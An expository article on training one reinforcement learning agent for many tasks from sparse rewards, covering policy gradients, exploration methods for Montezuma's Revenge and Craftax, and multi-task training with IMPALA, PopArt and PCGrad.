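# General-purpose reinforcement learning agents trained from sparse rewards

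## The proposal of one agent taught many tasks by occasional reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make actions that scored well more likely. Programs trained this way play Go and StarCraft better than nearly all humans, but each does only one thing. A more ambitious proposal is to build one agent that can do many tasks. It would learn each task by trying it and occasionally being told, by a person or a program, whether it succeeded, which is among the least laborious ways to teach it. Once the agent was good enough, its makers would copy it for everyone who needs the work done.

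The proposal has three parts: a single policy (the learned function that picks the agent's actions), a sparse reward, and copies of the trained policy. Each part can fail separately. One policy may lack the capacity for every task, an occasional reward may provide too little guidance, and a copy may work on its developers' machines but fail on a customer's.

### Filing an expense form

Suppose an office worker wants a program to file her expense claims. The program is the agent, and its environment is whatever it acts in, here a desktop with a receipt in the inbox, a browser, and the accounts department's web form. The agent gets a picture of the screen, responds with a click or some typing, and gets a new picture. Its policy is a neural network whose weights (millions or billions of numbers, written together as θ) determine how it behaves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist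 Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the interaction history and the task to a probability for each possible action. The history is included because one screenshot may not show whether the agent has already attached the receipt. An agent that always did the same thing would never find anything better, so the policy gives probabilities instead of a single fixed action.

One attempt, from the blank form to pressing "submit", is an episode, also called a rollout. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode, and here there is only one. When the episode ends, a verifier (a small program) looks up the claim in the accounts database, compares the amount, date, category and attachment with the right answers, and gives 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward because it comes only once, after perhaps sixty clicks. It doesn't show which click was wrong.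 A dense reward would come during the episode, for example a tenth of a point for each correct field.

Dense rewards are easier to learn from, but they can also teach the wrong behavior. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett describe both effects in *Raising AI*. If a task takes some skill before any reward arrives, a beginner gets the same score whatever it does and can't tell good actions from bad ones. In their small demonstration, a learner had to find its way across a 15-by-15 grid to a goal worth 100 points. Taking away one point for each bad move dramatically cut the number of training steps, though they stress that this is an illustration and doesn't prove the trick always helps. They also warn that a chess player who gets too many points for capturing pieces may pass up a certain win, because a longer game offers more pieces to capture. Similarly, an agent that earned points for each field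 of the expense form might fill in the easy fields and never submit it.

Someone also has to write all these intermediate rewards. This takes an afternoon for one form, but doing it for ten thousand tasks is the labour that the proposal is supposed to remove. Almost anyone, by contrast, can say whether a claim went through.

During training, the engineers periodically save the weights to a file called a snapshot, or checkpoint. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the same policy, so the agent needs to be trained only once, however many people use it.

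### One objective for many tasks

Now add a second task, booking meeting rooms, and keep going to the thousandth. Number the tasks k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write τ for an episode and R_k(τ) for its return on task k. The single policy should then maximise

J(θ) = Σ_k w_k E[R_k(τ)]

where E is the average over episodes that the policy itself produces on task k, and w_k is a weight for how much that task counts. With a reward of 0 or 1, E[R_k(τ)] is simply the success rate, and J is a weighted average of success rates if the weights add up to 1. Zhu writes down nearly the same objective, with an average over environments as well as tasks, since the same job can come up in many different offices or kitchens.

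Because J is a weighted sum, it can rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. Suppose expense forms have weight 0.9 and room bookings 0.1. A change to the agent's parameters that raises success on expense forms by 10 percentage points and lowers success on bookings by 30 still increases J, since it adds 0.09 and subtracts 0.03. J also leaves out tasks outside the sum, so a high value doesn't guarantee success on a new form introduced next year. Finally, the formula takes every R_k as given. Zhu does the same "for simplicity", and adds in a footnote that designing a suitable reward is an important engineering problem in its own right.

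How do the weights improve? The basic method, the policy gradient, needs only the agent's own episodes and their returns. Let the agent attempt a task several times, work out the average return b, and then for each episode change the weights by

θ ← θ + α (R_k(τ) − b) Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t, k)

Here π_θ is the policy, a_t is the action the agent took at step t, and h_t is everything it had seen and done up to that point. The term with ∇_θ is the direction to move the parameters θ to make a_t more probable given h_t, and α sets the size of the move. The bracket in front is positive if the episode beat the average, which makes all its actions more likely, and negative if it fell short, which makes them less likely. The trainer can apply the task weights w_k by drawing tasks in those proportions.

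Suppose the agent tries the expense form ten times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.2, so every action in the two successes gets a push of +0.8 and every action in the eight failures gets a push of −0.2. If the agent visited a weather page halfway through a successful attempt, the update makes that visit more likely too. This error is corrected only over many batches, as the weather page turns up in failures about as often as expected for an irrelevant action and the pushes cancel. These extra batches account for much of the additional training that sparse reward requires. If all ten attempts fail, the average and every push are 0, so the weights don't change.

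This update rule is not specific to expense forms, but a general learning algorithm can still produce narrow policies. A laboratory can run the rule from scratch on expenses, run it from scratch again on bookings, and finish with two networks, neither of which can do the other's job. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) makes this distinction in discussing a well-known system for Atari video games, whose single design could learn a whole set of games, but "disjointly". The paper calls for one learner that builds on its earlier skills. The objective J(θ) does at least require a single network, since the same θ appears in every term of the sum. This matters to anyone who hopes to distribute copies, because a thousand narrow policies mean a thousand files, and each new task means another training run, or what Bieger and colleagues call "a new cycle of manual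 system creation".

### From the child machine to the era of experience

Alan Turing proposed much of this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the paper that introduced his imitation game. In its last part, he asks how to make a machine converse like an adult. He guesses that this needs no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write the program in fifty years if none of their work were thrown away. To find a faster way, he suggests writing a program for a *child's* mind and then educating it. He hopes that a child's mind is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

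Part of that education is reward and punishment, and Turing's rule for it is close to a verbal description of the policy gradient. Events shortly before a punishment signal should become unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal should raise the probability of the events that led up to it. He had tried this on his own machine and taught it a few things, though he admits that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Two of his other remarks fit today's neural networks rather well. He recommends a random element, because he sees learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He also expects the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil.

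Turing then warns that if the teacher has no other way to reach the pupil, the information conveyed cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments (at most one bit each, if each is a plain yes or no). He imagines a child who must learn the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions and ends up very sore, because every "no" is a blow. Rewards can therefore be only part of teaching, and Turing adds what he calls "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher gives orders in some language. The machine first learns by reward to obey the language, and after that it needs far fewer rewards. In the office, an agent that understands the sentence "taxis go under Travel" avoids a long series of rejected claims.

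Turing believed in the child machine and in teaching it by reward, but he thought that reward alone, the purest form of the proposal, would be hopelessly slow.

Sixty-five years later, Mikolov and colleagues, then at Facebook's AI laboratory and the University of Trento, designed a curriculum for such a machine. Their Learner has one text input stream, which also carries the reward, and one text output stream. A Teacher sets tasks in a simple grid world of walls, water, apples and pears, and gives hints and rewards. At first the Teacher is a script, because people would slow training down; human users take over once the Learner has mastered the basics. The reward is either +1 or −1, so that those users only have to praise or blame. It comes mostly at the end of a task, grows rarer as the Learner becomes more capable, and might stop in its "adulthood". The Learner maximises average reward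 over time, so it does better by solving a task quickly, even though a slow solution earns the same reward.

The early lessons show how much help an agent needs to learn from sparse rewards. The Learner begins by producing random characters, and one of the first commands it must learn is "@E: I move.", which takes it one cell forward. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, random typing would produce those eleven characters about once in 18 quadrillion tries. So the Teacher first rewards repeating single characters, then words, then whole commands, and only much later finding an apple. The Teacher also names new skills ("this is called find an apple") so that the next task can use the name. This approach adds a planned sequence of lessons to Turing's language channel.

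The plan also covers what happens after school. Users receive a machine that has already learned to communicate, and from then on they correct it mostly by talking to it. In one example a son tells the machine that his elderly mother needs an hour of exercise a day, and it finds her a fifteen-minute yoga video and later suggests that she walk to the shop. Mikolov and colleagues even imagine a Learner that takes on larger jobs by replicating itself and coordinating the copies. What the roadmap lacks is the Learner. Its authors say openly that they have no concrete proposal yet for how to build one, and they worry that an artificial world may exaggerate some difficulties and leave out others that are common in real life. (They also get Turing slightly wrong. They take the sixty programmers as his estimate for building the child machine, when in his text they are the price of doing without one.)

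*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the current statement of the optimistic view. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In their account, reinforcement learning mastered games and simulators, where the problem is closed and the reward is exact, but never did the same in open-ended reality. Language models then gained great breadth by imitating human text, but imitation alone is unlikely to take a system far past what people already know. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to combine the two approaches and learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

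Silver and Sutton want an agent's rewards to be grounded in the results of its actions. A reward for a cake recipe is grounded if someone eats the cake and reports that it was good. Exam results, heart rates and the money an employee receives can also serve as grounded rewards. When an expert instead rates the recipe before anyone has baked the cake, Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", and an agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a recipe the expert fails to appreciate. To let one agent serve many goals, they sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes in what the user says and what happens in the environment, selects the signals that fit the goal (steps and sleep for "improve my fitness"), and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. A little human feedback would then guide a lot of autonomous learning.

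Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is impressive, but a proof checker is about as good as a verifier gets, because it is exact, takes little compute and is always available. No comparable verifier exists for a goal like "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton say they believe today's technology is already a sufficient foundation for the rest of their proposal, but their paper contains no experiment that tests this. They do concede that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that a reward function which adapts to complaints comes with no guarantee of perfect alignment. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment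 problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, goes further.

Snapshots also differ from the proposed agent in that they keep the weights they had when copied, while the agent learns throughout its life from its own long stream of experience. The gap is narrower than it looks, because the proposal's definition of learning includes adaptation to a model's current context with the weights unchanged. Still, Silver and Sutton are both now pursuing the stronger version, in which the weights keep changing. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, and in Sequoia Capital's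 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, "totally curable". He may be right, but neither the valuation nor the podcast can settle the question.

We can learn more from systems that people have built. One question is how an agent finds its first reward, since the update does nothing until it has one. Others are whether one network can learn dozens of tasks without forgetting some, and whether its skills carry over to tasks it never practised. Somebody also has to supply the tasks, and it matters how much the agent has already learned from pretraining on human text before its first reward. If one network can't learn everything at once, perhaps engineers can train specialists and merge them. The remaining issues are incorrect rewards, robots that can't practise a task a million times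 overnight, and how useful a copied snapshot of the agent remains in a different office.

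## Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of finding the first reward

Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game from 1984, is one of 57 Atari games that researchers use as a standard test of reinforcement learning. For years it was the best-known game in the set that agents failed at. The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope, cross to a ledge, go down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and take a key. The explorer earns no points before taking the key, and loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

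Early deep reinforcement learning agents explored using ε-greedy, which means they usually took the action that looked best so far and occasionally took a random one. This works in Pong, where a paddle moving at random sometimes hits the ball. Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* that such unstructured exploration is enough to reach the best possible Pong score. In Montezuma's Revenge, no action looks better than another until the agent has touched the key once, so it wanders at random and dies close to where it started. Every episode returns 0, which leaves the agent with no reward to learn from.

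Average scores hid the problem for a while. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) points out that the agents with the highest mean and median scores over the 57 games still did badly on Montezuma's Revenge and on Pitfall!, a jungle game with similarly rare rewards. Very high scores on easy games make up for a zero on a hard one, and the weighted sum J(θ) has the same weakness.

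### The cost of searching at random

Suppose a game offers 4 actions and the player must choose correctly 10 times in a row to score the first point. A player acting at random succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, or once in 1,048,576 tries on average. Each further decision multiplies the expected number of tries by 4, so 11 decisions take about 4.2 million tries and 20 take about 1.1 trillion. In Montezuma's Revenge, many slightly different routes lead to the key, which makes random success more likely than in this example. But an Atari joystick with its button allows 18 actions, and the walk to the key takes far more than 10 of them, which makes success less likely.

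An agent that keeps track of what it has tried can do far better than random search. Suppose a wrong decision ends the episode, the game always works the same way, and the agent can tell which of the ten positions it has reached. It records every action that failed at each position. After three failures at a position, the fourth action must be right, so the agent can get past that position in all later episodes. It therefore fails at most 3 × 10 = 30 times and succeeds by the 31st episode. With n decisions and A actions, the worst case is (A − 1)n + 1 episodes, while random search needs A^n on average. Theorists have proved more general versions of this result, in which chance plays a part and wrong moves lead to other places. The experience needed for directed exploration then grows as a polynomial in the number of states (the distinct situations the agent can be in), while random exploration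 can need exponentially more.

That guarantee is only useful if the states are few enough to list. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 possible colours, which makes 128^33,600 conceivable screens. The game can show only a tiny fraction of them, but an agent with a table of exact screens would still add a new entry for the same room whenever the skull rolled one pixel further. Nearly every screen would count as new, so the table could not guide exploration. Text has the same problem, since twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand can form 10^80 different sequences. To direct its exploration, the agent therefore needs some way to judge which observations are alike, and practical methods differ largely in where that judgement comes from.

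### A bonus for new screens

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a screen is. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen s into a list of numbers f(s). The numbers are arbitrary, but the same screen always produces the same ones. The second network, g, learns to predict f(s) from the screens that the agent visits. Its error, ‖g(s) − f(s)‖², is small in a room the agent knows well and large in one it has just entered. The agent receives this error as a bonus on top of the game's own points, so it has something to learn from before it first touches the key. Similar screens produce similar numbers, so a change in the skull's position gives a very small bonus, while a new room gives a large one.

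An obvious weakness is that the bonus runs out. Once every room within reach is familiar, the agent has no more reason to cross them, even if the treasure lies just beyond. Campos and colleagues object for this reason to fading bonuses in long training runs, since the final policy may not explore at all. They use a reward called Never Give Up, or NGU, which multiplies RND's slowly fading signal (kept between 1 and a fixed maximum) by a second one that starts afresh in each episode:

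r_episode = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(s), f(s_i))) + c)

Here f is a different network from RND's, and s_i runs over the most similar screens from earlier in the same episode. K measures how alike two screens are, with 1 for an exact match, and c is a constant. If c is small, a screen that matches one earlier screen earns about 1, one that matches four earns 1/2, and one that matches nine earns 1/3. The agent therefore earns more by moving on to screens it hasn't seen in that episode. It empties this memory when the episode ends, so the first room earns a high bonus again in the next one.

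A flickering torch could still look new forever. To prevent this, NGU trains the network f to predict from two successive screens which action the agent took between them. The flicker doesn't help predict the action, so f learns to filter it out.

Campos and colleagues tested whether learning to seek new screens helps an agent with the actual task. They trained agents with only the NGU reward for up to 16 billion frames, more than eight years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. They then froze each exploring policy and trained a new one on the game's points. The new policy could hand control to the frozen one for a random stretch of steps, or choose an extra action that let the frozen policy pick a single move. On twelve games this gave a median score of 368, on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a human 100, against 196 for the same kind of agent with ε-greedy exploration.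 Removing either way of using the frozen policy lowered the score to 224.

They also changed the scoring rules. In one version of Ms. Pac-Man, the player scored points only for eating ghosts and lost 10 for each dot eaten. The exploring policy often earned very low or negative scores under such rules, yet a new agent that borrowed its behaviour still learned faster and better. So the benefit doesn't depend on novelty-seeking also earning points. Continuing to train the exploring network on the new reward worked less well in the hard games, because the network soon lost its exploratory behaviour.

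All of this transfer happens within one game. The researchers trained a separate exploring policy for each game, and the tasks that used it had the same rooms, monsters and controls. They didn't test whether a policy that had learned to explore Montezuma's Revenge would explore Pitfall! any better than an untrained one, although transfer between games is more valuable for an agent meant to do many jobs.

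### Go-Explore and the saved game

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching the edge of the area it has explored, but the agent still has to get back there on every attempt, usually while making some random moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, one random move on a ledge can be fatal. Go-Explore, a method by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, separates returning to explored areas from exploring new ones.

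The program shrinks each screen to a very coarse picture and treats all screens with the same coarse picture as one place. It keeps an archive of places, each with a saved game and the route that led there. It picks a promising place from the archive, often one it has seldom visited, loads the saved game, and plays on, mostly at random. It adds any new place it reaches to the archive, and replaces an existing entry when it finds a better route to that place. Then it picks again. In the ten-decision example, this removes the exponential growth in search time, because the program never has to rely on luck to repeat a stretch it has already solved.

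Outside games, an agent often can't return to an earlier state by loading a save. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, and while a company can restore a virtual desktop after a failed expense claim, it can't unsend an email to the accounts department. After its search, Go-Explore trains an ordinary neural policy to reproduce the best routes from the normal start of the game despite random disturbances, so the finished agent needs no saved games. Another version also avoids saved games during the search by training a policy to return to a chosen place, but the agent must then learn how to get there.

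The other objection concerns the coarse pictures. Kapturowski and colleagues accept that Go-Explore reached human level across the Atari games, but they describe its way of shrinking the screen as highly specific to Atari. This seems to me the more serious objection, or at least the harder one to fix. In an expense form, a single changed digit may matter more than a completely different page background, and no general rule for shrinking pictures would account for that.

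### Agent57 and its 32 policies

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games. It builds on the NGU reward and addresses a problem that any novelty bonus creates. An agent that always seeks novelty plays badly once it has learned where the points are, and the right balance between exploring and scoring differs from game to game.

Agent57 learns a family of 32 policies. Policy j maximises the game's reward plus β_j times the novelty reward, so a policy with a small β_j mostly collects points and one with a large β_j mostly explores. Each policy also has its own discount factor γ_j, so a reward t steps away counts for γ_j^t of its value. With γ_j = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, and with γ_j = 0.999 for about 0.37. A policy with a higher discount factor can therefore learn from a far-off key that would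 have almost no effect on a policy with a lower one.

A separate controller chooses which of the 32 policies plays the next episode. Because the policies' returns are unknown and change over time, the controller tries them all and favours those that have recently earned the most. Exploratory policies can then play most of the early episodes, until another policy scores reliably. The policies share network weights, but Agent57 predicts game reward and novelty reward with two separate networks so that learning about one doesn't disturb the other.

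Kapturowski and colleagues report that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the human benchmark on every game. Their own agent, MEME, reached the same standard in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. One of its changes was to train all 32 policies on every episode, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it. The reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

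Seventy-five days is still a long time to spend learning an Atari game, and the trained network can play only that game. One learning method succeeded on all 57 games, but it trained a new network from scratch for each. Agent57's 32 policies are different ways of playing a single game, and none of them can play the next one. Training one network on many games is a separate problem.

### Craftax and the price of 20 billion steps

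The rooms of Montezuma's Revenge never change, so an agent can get far by learning one route. Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built for research, generates a new world for every episode. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, sleeps, fights, and descends through nine floors to a final boss. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that the game has 43 possible actions and that each observation contains 8,268 numbers. An episode can last 100,000 actions.

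Craftax rewards an agent for completing achievements from a list, and the first ones are easy. Later achievements each depend on several earlier ones, so reaching each is in effect like finding a first reward again. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports an abrupt drop in success even in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with one floor. After a billion steps, the agent made a wooden pickaxe in 100% of attempts, a stone one in 91%, and an iron one, which also requires iron, coal and a furnace, in 0%.

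Progress on the full game was slow for a long time. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent reached 18% of the maximum reward. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), runs of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, averaged 18.4%, or 41.5 points out of 226. Novelty bonuses have not been an obvious solution either. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) found that a method without a bonus was competitive with PPO and RND variants that had one, at a billion steps each.

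In September 2026, Daphne Cornelisse reported that a policy with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch for 20 billion steps, reached 71% of the maximum return, far above the other results. This single result deserves some caution until other groups repeat it. The most visible difference is the training budget, twenty times the usual billion steps, but more steps alone may not explain the higher return. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO run of 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic in which the gains began to shrink at around 10 billion. At that point the agent managed nearly every achievement but found a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

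Saved games help here too. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) used language-model coding agents to write and revise a program that plays the game. When the agents received only the results of whole episodes, the share of worlds in which the program reached the last floor stalled at 0.29%. Since the program has to pass eight floors in a row, this corresponds to an average pass rate of about 48% per floor. Feedback on each floor raised the share to 10.45%, and restarting from saved games raised it to 15.09%. After further rounds of revision, with feedback on longer-lasting goals and the program's beliefs about the game, it was 50.49%, or about 92% per floor.

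When Gallego gave an agent the most advanced form of feedback but no working program to start from, it proposed 31 changes and kept none, because no version reached the last floor and there was nothing to compare. Rewarding each stage separately would have been a poor substitute. In Gallego's example, a subroutine that succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player exhausted, with a 20% chance of finishing, gives an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the player well supplied, with a 50% chance of finishing, gives 0.40. The coding agents could also read the game's source code, so they began with knowledge that a policy trained from scratch has to discover. Gallego introduced each kind of feedback after seeing where the previous one failed, in a single line of development, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

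Running 20 billion steps is practical in Craftax because the simulator is fast. Matthews and colleagues ran a billion steps of Craftax-Classic in under an hour on one graphics processor, and at that speed 20 billion take less than a day. On an office desktop, if an expense form takes two seconds to respond to each click, 20 billion clicks take about 1,270 years on one machine, or about fifteen months on a thousand machines running day and night.

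Tasks like this need an agent that learns from far fewer steps. One approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and let the agent practise on its predictions. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that reached 69.66% of the maximum on Craftax-Classic this way after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for human players. PPO reaches about 90% on the same game, but with a thousand times as many steps. A million two-second clicks would take 23 days on a single desktop. That would be practical for a company, provided the model predicted an office as well as it predicts a small grid world. The other approach is to pretrain the policy on what people have written, so that the agent doesn't start from random behaviour.

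## Atari-57 and DMLab-30 with one network for many games

Agent57 trained a separate network for each of the 57 Atari games. In *IMPALA* (2018), Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues at DeepMind had already trained a single set of weights on all 57 games, and another on the thirty 3D levels of DMLab-30.

Training one network on many games takes a great deal of experience. The Atari network played 200 million frames of each game, or 11.4 billion in all, which would take six years to play on one console. So the researchers first needed a way to play many games in parallel and learn from all of them.

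### Many actors and one learner

IMPALA divides the work between many actors and a learner. Each actor is a process that runs one copy of a game. It fetches the latest weights, plays a fixed number of steps with them, and sends the learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards. The learner computes updates from batches of these records on a graphics processor, so it never has to wait for a slow game to load. With actors running on 500 processor cores, the system handled 250,000 frames a second. To train on several games, IMPALA assigns each game its own share of the actors.

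The records are always a little out of date, because the learner has usually changed the weights several times while the actor was playing. If the actor pressed "jump" with probability 0.5 and the current policy would do so with probability 0.1, the record contains too many jumps. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace. It compares the two probabilities at each step t and caps their ratio at 1:

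ρ_t = min(1, π(a_t | x_t) / π_old(a_t | x_t))

Here x_t is what the actor saw, π is the learner's policy and π_old is the actor's. The jump gets a weight of 0.2. The learner also has a value function V, a network output that predicts the return from x_t onwards and replaces the plain average b in the policy gradient. V-trace trains it towards the target

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_t γ^(t−s) (ρ_s ⋯ ρ_{t−1}) ρ_t (r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t))

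The last bracket measures how much better or worse step t turned out than V predicted. The product in front of it shrinks if the current policy would probably not have reached step t. After two steps with weight 0.2, for example, everything that follows has a weight of at most 0.04. The cap stops a single record from dominating an update, but it also makes V estimate the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one.

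On a laser tag level, agents trained with V-trace earned an average return of 31.3, and agents trained without any correction earned 5.0. On a level where agents find goals in a maze, the figures were 229.2 and 94.9. A simpler correction did slightly better than V-trace on two of the five levels tested, but it did worse on most of the five when the records were older.

### Thirty levels and a small gain from sharing

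The thirty levels form a test suite called DMLab-30. *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* (Soyer, Purves and Espeholt, 2018) lists tasks such as foraging for mushrooms, opening doors with keys, following written commands and planning a path that the player can't retrace. Some levels look like a desert at dawn and others like a brightly painted maze. All of them use the same first-person view and the same actions, and the network isn't told which level it is playing.

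Espeholt and colleagues capped each level's score at 100%, the human level, before averaging, so that a superhuman score on one level can't make up for failure on another. Thirty separately trained networks averaged 44.5%, while the single network reached 46.5%. It reached 49.4% with population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and copies the settings of the better ones to the rest. The separate networks didn't get this extra tuning, so the fair comparison is between 44.5% and 46.5%, both of which come from the best runs of each kind. Still, one network learned thirty tasks with no visible loss in performance, and it gained most on the language and laser tag levels, where several tasks need similar skills.

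Sharing can also help an agent find a first reward. *Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) put an agent in a room of objects in four shapes and four colours, with sixteen tasks that each rewarded only one kind of object. The network receives the current goal as an input, and the learner uses every episode to update its predictions for all sixteen goals, including those the agent wasn't pursuing. This let the network learn all the tasks from less total experience than sixteen specialists needed.

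The advantage was larger when the tasks formed a chain. In another experiment, the agent had to collect a key, a lock, a door and a chest in that order, and any mistake reset the sequence. An agent trained only to collect the chest would almost never see a reward. But an agent looking for doors sometimes finds a chest afterwards by chance, and the learner can use that experience to train the chest policy. This only works if the environment reports the reward for every task at every step. In an office, that would mean running the verifiers for all tasks on each episode, which takes little compute for database checks but a lot of work if a person has to judge.

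The single network did less well on Atari, reaching a median of 59.7% and a mean of 176.9% over the 57 games. IMPALA networks trained separately on each game had a mean of 957.6%, and Reactor, another DeepMind agent, had a median of 187% with one network per game. One reason is that Atari games have little in common in their looks or rules, so a shared network can reuse less of what it learns.

### PopArt and the game that pays a thousand times more

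Suppose game A gives 1,000 points for each success and game B gives 1. In both, the network predicts half the points for a success, and the agent then succeeds. The error is 500 in game A and 0.5 in game B. The updates to the policy and the value function are both proportional to this error, so, other things being equal, game A moves the shared weights a thousand times as far. This is equivalent to giving game A a thousand times game B's weight w_k in the objective J(θ), though nobody chose that weighting. Returns also vary widely between real games. In *Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2019) found that the average return their agent was predicting rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling.

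The usual remedy is to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points then counts as much as a ghost worth 200, so the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Clipping also doesn't correct for how often rewards arrive, so a game that rewards the agent every second still produces far larger returns than one that does so every minute. Engineers can't solve this by choosing a fixed scale for each game in advance, because returns grow as the agent improves.

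PopArt adjusts the scale during training. It keeps a running mean μ of the returns G and a running mean ν of their squares:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The constant β is small (0.0003 in the experiments), so the statistics change slowly. The network no longer predicts the return directly. Its last layer computes a normalised prediction n(s) = w·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the list of features that the earlier layers produce for screen s. The learner trains n(s) to match (G − μ)/σ, which has a similar size in every game, and recovers the ordinary prediction as

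v(s) = σ n(s) + μ

This creates a new difficulty. Whenever μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, every prediction v(s) jumps, even though the network has learned nothing about the game. To prevent this, PopArt also changes the last layer, choosing w′ and b′ so that for every possible f(s)

σ′(w′·f(s) + b′) + μ′ = σ(w·f(s) + b) + μ

Matching the terms that multiply f(s) gives w′ = σw/σ′, and matching the remaining terms gives b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

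For example, let μ = 100, σ = 50, w·f(s) = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The normalised prediction is 0.4, so v(s) = 120. If μ rises to 200 and σ to 100, an unchanged last layer would predict 240. PopArt halves w·f(s) to 0.15 and sets b′ = (5 + 100 − 200)/100 = −0.95. The normalised prediction is now −0.8, and v(s) is 200 − 80 = 120, as before.

Each game has its own μ, σ and value output. The policy uses one set of outputs for all games and receives no label identifying the game. The value outputs are used only in training, so the trained policy can run without them.

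| Test | One network, IMPALA | One network, IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DMLab-30, test levels (capped mean) | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games. Hessel and colleagues also tested a network with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from normalisation rather than the additional outputs. Plain IMPALA's DMLab-30 score is higher than in the 2018 paper because the researchers gave the agent more ways to turn its head, which some levels require. A shared network's low score can therefore have causes other than sharing.

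Rescaling narrowed the gap on Atari, but the median score of 110.7% is still well below Reactor's 187%. With that median, as many as 28 of the 57 games could be below human level. Agent57 later exceeded human level on all 57, but it used a separate network for each game.

If every task gives a reward of either 0 or 1, like the expense form, no task's reward can be a thousand times larger than another's. The scale of the updates still varies with the success rate p, because the standard deviation of such a reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a task the agent solves half the time and about 0.1 for a task it solves once in a hundred attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation increases a success's margin over the mean reward from 0.99 to about 10 on the harder task, and from 0.5 to 1 on the easier one. Rare successes then have more influence on the shared weights, which is probably desirable,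 but this includes successes that happened by luck.

### Gradients that point in different directions

PopArt rescales each game's gradient (the change to the weights that would improve play at that game) but does not change its direction. Two games can still push the same weights in opposite directions, which is called gradient interference.

If a network has only two weights, the gradients for two tasks might be g₁ = (6, 2) and g₂ = (−2, 1). A small step d changes the return on each task by roughly the dot product of that task's gradient with d. The dot product of the two gradients is 6 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −10, which is negative, so a small step along either gradient lowers the return on the other task. A step along their sum, (4, 3), raises the return on task 1 by about 30 times the step size and lowers the return on task 2 by about 5 times the step size.

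PCGrad, a method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. When the dot product is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. Here g₁ becomes (6, 2) + 2 × (−2, 1) = (2, 4), which is at right angles to g₂, and g₂ becomes (−0.5, 1.5), at right angles to g₁. The new sum is (1.5, 5.5). Task 1 now improves by 20 instead of 30, and task 2 improves by 2.5 instead of getting worse.

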